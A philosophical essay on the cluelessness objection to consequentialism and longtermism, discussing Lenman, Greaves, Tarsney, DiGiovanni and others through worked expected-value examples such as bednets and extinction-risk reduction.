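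Lenman also calls it "sophistry" to treat an expected value of zero that reflects total ignorance like one that reflects knowledge that nothing important will happen. Chappell accepts that the two situations differ but thinks the difference should appear in our attitudes. We should feel far more anguish when we are ignorant, and wish for more information. Expected value theory gives a more definite difference, which is how much that information is worth. If one of two acts will make the year 3000 better by 1,000 units and you can't tell which, finding out before you choose is worth 500 units on average, whereas it is worth nothing if you already know that the acts make no difference. The same choice is therefore right in both situations only when you have no chance to investigate.

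Lenman's remaining objection is that some trivial acts may have no massive effects. If large unknown effects weaken known reasons, a consequentialist would then have more reason to do some trivial good than to save a life. This would be absurd, but Chappell has already given us grounds to reject that premise.

### Other replies to Lenman

Joanna Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) also appeals to statistics. She argues that even if we can't know what a single act will do, we can know that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and can adopt strategies based on them. Similarly, we can predict the average of a thousand dice throws without being able to predict any one of them. A strategy might be a rule, a trait of character or a direct attempt to maximize expected value. Burch-Brown acknowledges that she has to assume that the events behave as if they had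 a stable probability distribution. We have records of many dice throws, but none of what kindness does over 5,000 years compared with what would have happened without it. Our experience supports her claim about near effects, but she needs something like the principle of indifference for distant ones.

Tyler Cowen would exempt "big" acts from the objection, since preventing a nuclear war, for example, might do so much good that unknown effects would be unlikely to outweigh it. Burch-Brown worries that larger acts will have correspondingly larger hidden consequences. This worry is weaker if the hidden consequences come from changes in who is born, because helping the old lady may eventually lead to an entirely different population, and a larger act cannot change more than that. If wars and governments would be the same whoever was born, independent differences of about 100,000 units of welfare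 per generation would typically add up to about 3 million units over 1,000 generations. Saving 100 million people would outweigh that if each life is worth at least one unit. But if future wars do depend on who is born, one of them could easily kill more people than the act saved. Cowen's reply also doesn't help with most of the choices people make.

Lenman wondered in passing whether talk of what would have happened otherwise might be "metaphysical nonsense on stilts", and Hájek believes it is. Hájek adds that even if there were such facts, we would be too clumsy to use them. Suppose God told you that entering a pub 17 milliseconds after six o'clock would lead to a world full of Buddhas and Einsteins, and that entering a millisecond later would lead to one full of Hitlers and Stalins. You couldn't time your entry precisely enough to benefit from the advice.

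Hájek would therefore define the right act by the objective chances of its possible results. This definition has the independent advantage of explaining why it would be so wrong for a psychopath to connect a doomsday device to a fair coin. We can't truly say beforehand that billions of people would die, only that there is a 50% chance of it, and that chance makes the act so wrong. Hájek is also almost certain that donating to Oxfam has a better distribution of possible results than going on a killing spree. On his board of pegs, moving the point from which the balls drop moves the whole pile at the bottom in the same direction. But the pile moves predictably because the pegs deflect balls equally to both sides. Lenman could ask how we know that history is like this, and Hájek doesn't explain it beyond a reference to Shiller.

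A consequentialist could also concede that we are clueless and deny that it matters. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. Sceptics say we can't know that we aren't dreaming, but few people conclude from this that there is no world independent of our minds. Dorsey thinks cluelessness should be no more of a problem for consequentialism. The comparison is a good reply to the idea that a truth has to be knowable, but a weaker reason to ignore remote effects, because we have no evidence that we are dreaming and quite good evidence, from the biology of conception, that our acts have large effects we can't foresee.

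Chappell agrees that ignorance would not refute the theory. If we had no idea how to do good, he says, that would be sad, but it would not follow that doing good isn't what matters. Joe Slater (2026), in *The Journal of Ethics*, likewise suggests that consequentialists can accept widespread ignorance. This is a fair answer to the complaint that consequentialism can't guide us, but not to the argument about Hitler, which starts from something we do know.

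Slater's other suggestion is to look at "closed scenarios", cases described so that massive remote effects are impossible. If the last two people alive are on a spaceship that will explode in an hour, and one of them tortures the other, a consequentialist can condemn the torture without worrying about remote effects. So the theory would not leave us clueless about every possible act. But hardly any real choice is closed, and the Holocaust was about as far from closed as an act can be. Slater doesn't expect many people to be satisfied with either response, and thinks our dissatisfaction may reveal what we demand from a moral theory.

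### Whether other moral theories escape

Lenman thinks that people who reject consequentialism can avoid the problem, because they should not ordinarily regard invisible consequences as a moral concern. He grants that such consequences matter, but only in the way that an earthquake or a meteor impact does. In his view, we can't sensibly bring up Hitler's crimes when we discuss the character of somebody who saved Hitler's distant ancestor.

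This is plausible about blame but much less plausible about what we should care about, as Chappell argues with the example of a magic box. The gods tell you that opening it will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one, but not which. You have no more reason to open it than to leave it shut. But you should desperately want to know what it does, and it would be callous not to care.

Other theories can't easily ignore consequences either, as Smart and Greaves pointed out. Hájek quotes John Rawls, a critic of utilitarianism, who called a theory that ignored consequences "irrational, crazy". He also borrows an example from the virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse, in which a surgeon who wants to act charitably still has to work out whether an operation will help the patient. A defender of Lenman might answer that the surgeon needs to know only about the next few years, but would then have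 to explain why later effects don't count. If it is because unforeseeable goods and harms are equally probable, consequentialists can give the same answer. If it is because later effects don't matter morally, we are back to shrugging at the box.

Cluelessness may be an even bigger problem for some rivals of consequentialism. Many deontologists, who believe in duties that do not depend only on results, think doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. MacAskill and Mogensen's paralysis argument starts from this view. Suppose driving to the shops is equally likely to cause a distant death or to prevent one, and causing a death counts twice as heavily as preventing one. Leaving aside the benefit of the shopping, the expected moral value of the drive is (1/2 × −2) + (1/2 × 1) = −1/2. Most other things you could do also have negative expected value, so on this view you ought to stay at home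 and do as little as possible. The principle of indifference does not help here, because the argument already assumes that the probabilities are equal.

Williamson (2022), in *On Cluelessness*, defends a refined version of the distinction between doing and allowing harm that is supposed to give sensible verdicts under uncertainty. But Williamson also uses cluelessness against another alternative to consequentialism, on which we should satisfy the strongest set of competing claims while ignoring claims too small to be relevant. Williamson also doesn't think a moral principle is false just because well-meaning people can't use it to decide what to do. On this view, Lenman's argument is reduced to a point about moral knowledge. The steps about Hitler fit that reading well, but they count only against consequentialists who say that Hitler's guilt depends on how the rest of history turns out.

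## Complex cluelessness and the dispute over longtermist priorities

The reply to Lenman works when every story about what an act might lead to has an equally plausible counterpart for the alternative. Greaves thinks that many important choices are not like this. She calls our ignorance complex cluelessness when three conditions hold for a pair of acts:

1. We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the other.
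2. We have some reasons to think the reverse.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators consistently ranked it near the top when she was writing, and their standard calculation counted only the deaths the nets prevent among children under five. Saving a child may give them another 60 years of life, which is a great benefit, but it also adds a person to the population for that time, and perhaps children and grandchildren later. Parents whose children survive may go on to have fewer, which offsets some of the increase. David Roodman, whose work on this she cites, thought the offset was nearly complete where women have about two children each, but only a third to a half in places like Niger and Mali.

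If the population does grow, the extra people may have good ideas and pay taxes, but they will also need land and burn fuel. Greaves thinks there are reasonable arguments on both sides, and the total effect on other people may well be larger than the benefit to the child. She also mentions Emily Clough's worry that foreign-funded health services make governments less likely to provide good ones and citizens less likely to demand them.

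Some made-up numbers show why the principle of indifference doesn't help here. Suppose the child's own life is worth 60 units, and the effects on everyone else are worth either 200 or −200, with probability p that they are good. The expected value of saving the child is 60 + 200p − 200(1 − p), or 400p − 140. If p is 1/2, this is 60, as if we had ignored everyone else. If p is below 0.35, it is negative. With the old lady we had a reason to set p at 1/2, because the stories on the two sides were exact counterparts. But an argument about carbon emissions is not the counterpart of an argument about inventions, and nothing makes their weights equal. As Greaves points out, no plausible principle requires us to be 50% confident whenever the arguments on a question are inconclusive.

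An orthodox Bayesian would tell us to settle on some value of p anyway and act on it. Greaves allows that this may be right, but she explores the idea that our credences should be imprecise, which means representing our beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of one. If the evidence rules out values of p below 0.3 and above 0.7 but favours none in between, we keep every value in that range, and the expected value of saving the child runs from −20 to 140.

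This differs from a tie, where adding one unit of value to either act would make it the better choice. Here, adding one unit to saving the child changes the range to −19 to 141, and we still can't tell which act is better. Greaves makes a related point with the story of Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't choose between two equally good options. A sensible ass would have picked one at random without distress, whereas donors who feel clueless are uneasy. She therefore doubts any rule that makes both acts permissible, or both forbidden, because we could then pick at random too. She prefers to say that it is indeterminate which act is permissible.

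She is less sure that the unease is justified. Choosing a job, having children, giving up caffeine and going to war all meet her three conditions, yet few people find such choices paralysing, and she suspects that something is wrong with those who do. So either worried donors are overreacting or her conditions don't explain their worry. There is also a third possibility, because most people choosing a job care mainly about themselves and those close to them, and have some experience of how jobs affect them. Someone who weighed the job's effects on everybody who will ever live might be just as clueless about it as about bednets.

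The line between simple and complex cluelessness may not be very sharp either. Helping the old lady could make passers-by slightly kinder, or make her too trusting of strangers. These are specific reasons of different kinds, one for helping and one against, and almost any act will have reasons like these. We treat the case as simple because we assume such tendencies are too weak to matter.

### Whether charities need a long-term justification

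Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with the time and money they give, and many had relied on calculations like the one for bednets. Some members of the Effective Altruism Forum concluded from Greaves's argument that anyone who values future people must justify a charity by its long-term effects if these probably outweigh its near-term effects and no symmetry lets us ignore them. By analogy, if each button on a panel did something to all 1,000 guests in a hotel, it would be odd to choose one based only on what it did to the guest in room 327, even if that were easy to find out. Bednets might still be the best choice, but someone would have to show that saving lives now is good for later centuries.

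An obvious objection to this is that the long-term effects may die away, like Smart's ripples in a pond. Forum members who wanted a long-term justification answered with the identity argument, that an act's effects multiply once it changes who is conceived. This answers Smart but doesn't support their conclusion, because changes in who is born are the standard example of simple cluelessness and add nothing to the expected value of either act. Economic growth is a better example for their purposes, because it may make people more patient and cooperative but also increases emissions. At least one person who had argued this way wrote in 2024 that the argument was overconfident in places and confused in others.

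Some critics replied that only predictable effects can guide us. Nobody can say what eating a vegan meal today will do in a thousand years, so there is nothing to take into account, and the people alive then will be better placed to help one another. This seems right about the meal, but bednets may have large effects that we can partly predict. The United Nations has projected that Africa's population will grow three- to fivefold by 2100. If the children bednets save have families of typical size, and their parents don't have correspondingly fewer children, the descendants' total welfare by 2100 will probably exceed the children's own. We can know this without knowing whether the larger population is good for the world overall.

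Others pointed out that the world absorbs small changes as well as amplifying them. If you stop to chat on your way to work, but would have wasted the time before a 9:30 meeting anyway, the delay may make no difference to your day. Similarly, faster growth in a country makes no lasting difference if a war later destroys it. Changes that affect conceptions are unlikely to be completely absorbed, because a delay of milliseconds can change who is conceived. But complete absorption is a serious possibility for systematic effects such as growth, and the recovery of the bombed cities that Thorstad describes is some evidence for it.

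A more radical proposal was to give no weight to any effect whose size nobody has estimated. If I hear that bednets increase the population and that a larger population harms the climate, but nobody gives me any numbers, I should treat this like the story of the old lady and the dictator. But people could use the same reasoning to discard almost any effects. Saving a child probably means that people will eat more chickens next year, and farmed chickens usually have bad lives. Someone who knows that this effect is bad but can't weigh all the other effects could count the rest as zero. She would conclude that we shouldn't save the child, by the same reasoning that led other people to count only the child's welfare.

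Defenders of the proposal can answer that we should count both effects, since we can estimate both, and ignore only the rest. That stops people from picking their favourite effect, but it makes the verdict depend on which effects researchers study first. If economists measured the emissions of extra people before anybody measured the value of those people's inventions, bednets might look harmful until the second study came out.

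### How long-term effects wash out

Most of this dispute is about whether an act's expected effects shrink over time because we get worse at predicting them, not whether its actual effects shrink. In Smart's pond, the ripples might be as high as ever on the far shore, but if we can't tell whether a crest or a trough will arrive at a given moment, our best estimate of the water level is what it would have been without the ripples.

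One model discussed on the Forum makes this precise. An altruist forecasts the good an act will do in each future year. Her forecast for year t, s(t), equals the true benefit plus an error with variance f(t). Before she sees the forecast, she expects zero benefit in any year, with variance σ². If the benefit and the error are both normally distributed, the benefit she should expect after seeing the forecast is s(t) / (1 + f(t)/σ²). She cares equally about people at all times, but because f(t) grows with time, she behaves as if she discounted later people's welfare.

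Suppose a bednet programme has a forecast benefit of 100 years of healthy life per year for 70 years, and a climate programme has a forecast benefit of 50 per year from year 200 to year 1000. At face value, the climate programme has the larger benefit, 40,000 years of healthy life to 7,000. If the error variance grows in proportion to time and reaches σ² after a century, the climate programme still has the larger benefit, about 6,500 to 5,300. If it reaches σ² after ten years, the bednet programme has the larger benefit, about 2,100 to 800.

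Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Christian Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that experts who forecast political and economic events often do little better than chance, and that forecasts get worse as the horizon lengthens. He also notes, though, that there is no good collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

Critics of longtermism have cited an extrapolation from randomised trials. Its central estimate is that a benefit forecast for 561 years ahead should be counted at only a tenth of its predicted size, though other assumptions give anything from 68 to about 13,000 years. The critics wrongly infer that 90% of an act's effects occur before then. If the error variance grows in proportion to time and the forecast is of a constant benefit for a million years, the first 561 years contain only about 24% of the expected total. The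 expected yearly benefit falls roughly in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow for the early years to dominate. If the benefit had no end date, the total would be finite only if the error variance grew faster than in proportion to time.

The model also assumes that, without a forecast, good and harm balance out. This is reasonable in cases of simple cluelessness but begs the question in cases of complex cluelessness.

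### Extinction and other persistent states

Some long-run outcomes are easier to predict than growing uncertainty over time would suggest. For example, if humans are extinct in 2900, they will very probably be extinct in 3000. Tarsney therefore models attempts to put the world into a lasting state. Such an attempt makes a lasting difference only if the world would otherwise have stayed out of that state. If a country would have adopted a reform ten years later anyway, campaigning for it now gains only ten extra years of the reform, however durable it is.

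Extinction passes this test unusually well because nobody is left to replace the dead, which is why Smart exempted it. Tarsney allows that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, but thinks it safe to assume this would happen at most about once in a million years.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health programmes, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk of extinction. He assumes that if everybody worked only on reducing that risk for the next thousand years, they could raise humanity's chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, he estimates that it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, a figure he considers very conservative.

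If the money does make the difference, the benefit lasts until some later event cancels it, either by destroying civilization after all or by replacing one that had died out. Let r be the expected number of such events per year. If people stay on Earth and enjoy 6 billion years of healthy life annually, the expected benefit after the first thousand years is roughly (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹)/r, or 0.00012/r. This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. If people settle other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of inhabited stars grows with roughly the cube of time, and r only needs to be below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years.

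Tarsney admits that the threshold for an Earthbound civilization is hard to meet, but it depends heavily on his pessimistic starting point. If $1 million lowered the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system one day held a hundred times as much welfare as Earth does now, one event in about 170 years would be rare enough to meet it.

Tarsney also argues that we shouldn't rely on a single guess for each number. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars, and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is one in a million or lower. That is enough to make reducing extinction risk at least 47 times as valuable as public health. But nearly all of this advantage comes from a scenario with a probability of one in a million, in which the money has a one-in-50-trillion chance of making a difference. Tarsney thinks that longtermism holds up if we simply maximize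 expected value, but he worries that doing so here may be fanatical. I'm more worried about his assumption that the money would help rather than harm.

### Whether longtermists are clueless too

In September 2025, members of the Forum debated whether far-future effects are the most important determinant of what we ought to do. Many opponents said that we can't predict such effects. Supporters replied that we may be living through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk of extinction will stay low for a very long time. If so, getting through it would do enormous good, and we wouldn't need to predict much else about the far future.

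Another exchange concerned carbon dioxide, some of which stays in the air for tens of thousands of years. One side took this as proof that some effects last. The other replied that an extra kilogram emitted today need not mean an extra kilogram in the air a thousand years from now, because something else may offset it by then. Smart had made much the same argument about population.

Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments* (2026), makes a more radical objection, which counts against longtermist and near-term projects alike. It concerns impartial altruism, which gives equal weight to everyone's welfare wherever and whenever they live, and it has three premises:

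1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need a reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the act looks good by some rule of thumb.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason, and the acts are incomparable.
3. Our understanding is that coarse for every pair of acts.

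If all three are true, impartial altruism never favours one act over another. The third premise rests mainly on what DiGiovanni calls unawareness: we can describe some outcomes only vaguely, and others have never occurred to anyone. For example, the phrase "misaligned AIs take over" covers many futures of very different value. Effective altruists have also repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good project look bad, or the reverse, and there are probably more they haven't discovered.

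Tarsney's figures show how much this could matter. Suppose our evidence leaves open whether the $1 million raises humanity's chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ or lowers it by half as much. If people settle the stars and r is one in a million, the expected value ranges from 47 million times that of the public health programme to minus 24 million times. A bigger future widens the range in both directions. Public health is not a safe alternative either, because on the same figures a health programme that lowered the chance of survival by only 5 × 10⁻²² would do more harm than good in expectation.

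William MacAskill and others have answered that we should treat the effects nobody has thought of as cancelling out in expectation. DiGiovanni replies that each new consideration we discover should change our view of those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. This reply is unconvincing if it concerns only future discoveries, because I can expect to learn how a coin landed and still give heads a probability of 1/2 now. It is more convincing about the discoveries we have already made, since they are evidence about the considerations we haven't discovered, and we have no agreed way to weigh that evidence.

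Another objection is that our intuitions about what does good are surely a little better than chance, and that this might be enough. After all, the visitor in Norcross's largest example should choose life for Smith despite having barely more than an even chance of saving more people. But the visitor knows how the coins work, whereas DiGiovanni points out that nobody has direct evidence that our intuitions about total consequences track the truth. Those intuitions might reflect which possibilities we happen to find interesting.

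The argument might also seem to prove too much, since we make sensible decisions in ordinary life despite being unaware of many things. DiGiovanni answers that we can trust our judgement where we understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. We have both when we plan a journey but neither when we try to improve the next million years. This explains well why Greaves's everyday examples don't trouble us, but it makes the argument depend on how much understanding and past success we require before trusting our judgement.

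Treating options as incomparable also faces a standard objection. Suppose you find donating some money incomparable both with keeping it and with keeping it plus an extra pound. You might switch from keeping the money plus a pound to donating, then from donating to keeping the money, and end up a pound poorer with nothing gained. But you can avoid this by remembering what you started with and refusing the last switch. The objection depends on the principle that only the options still ahead of you should affect your choice. DiGiovanni finds this principle much less plausible than the first premise.

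What donors should do depends on where, if anywhere, they think the argument fails. If they may set aside the effects they are clueless about, which DiGiovanni calls bracketing, they should arguably favour near-term causes. Bracketing resembles the earlier proposal to ignore unquantified effects, so its defenders need an answer to the example of next year's chickens. If donors must make a best guess about all the effects, they should look for projects that still seem good after considering even very strange possibilities. DiGiovanni thinks that advocates of reducing extinction risk need to argue much more carefully that their projects pass this test. Donors who think the argument succeeds can still be guided by honesty or compassion, which don't require forecasting effects across the whole universe.

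In June 2026, *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred) invited essays in response to DiGiovanni and offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique. *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the competition received 76 essays. The philosopher Elliott Thornley won the $2,500 first prize for an essay that challenges the argument with "third actions and mixed actions", and one of the two runners-up defended a version of bracketing. The judges were DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Andreas Mogensen, who had himself raised a related challenge to longtermism. They saw some promise in the winning essays but, according to Aldred and Tremlett, did not significantly change their minds, and the large prize remains unclaimed.
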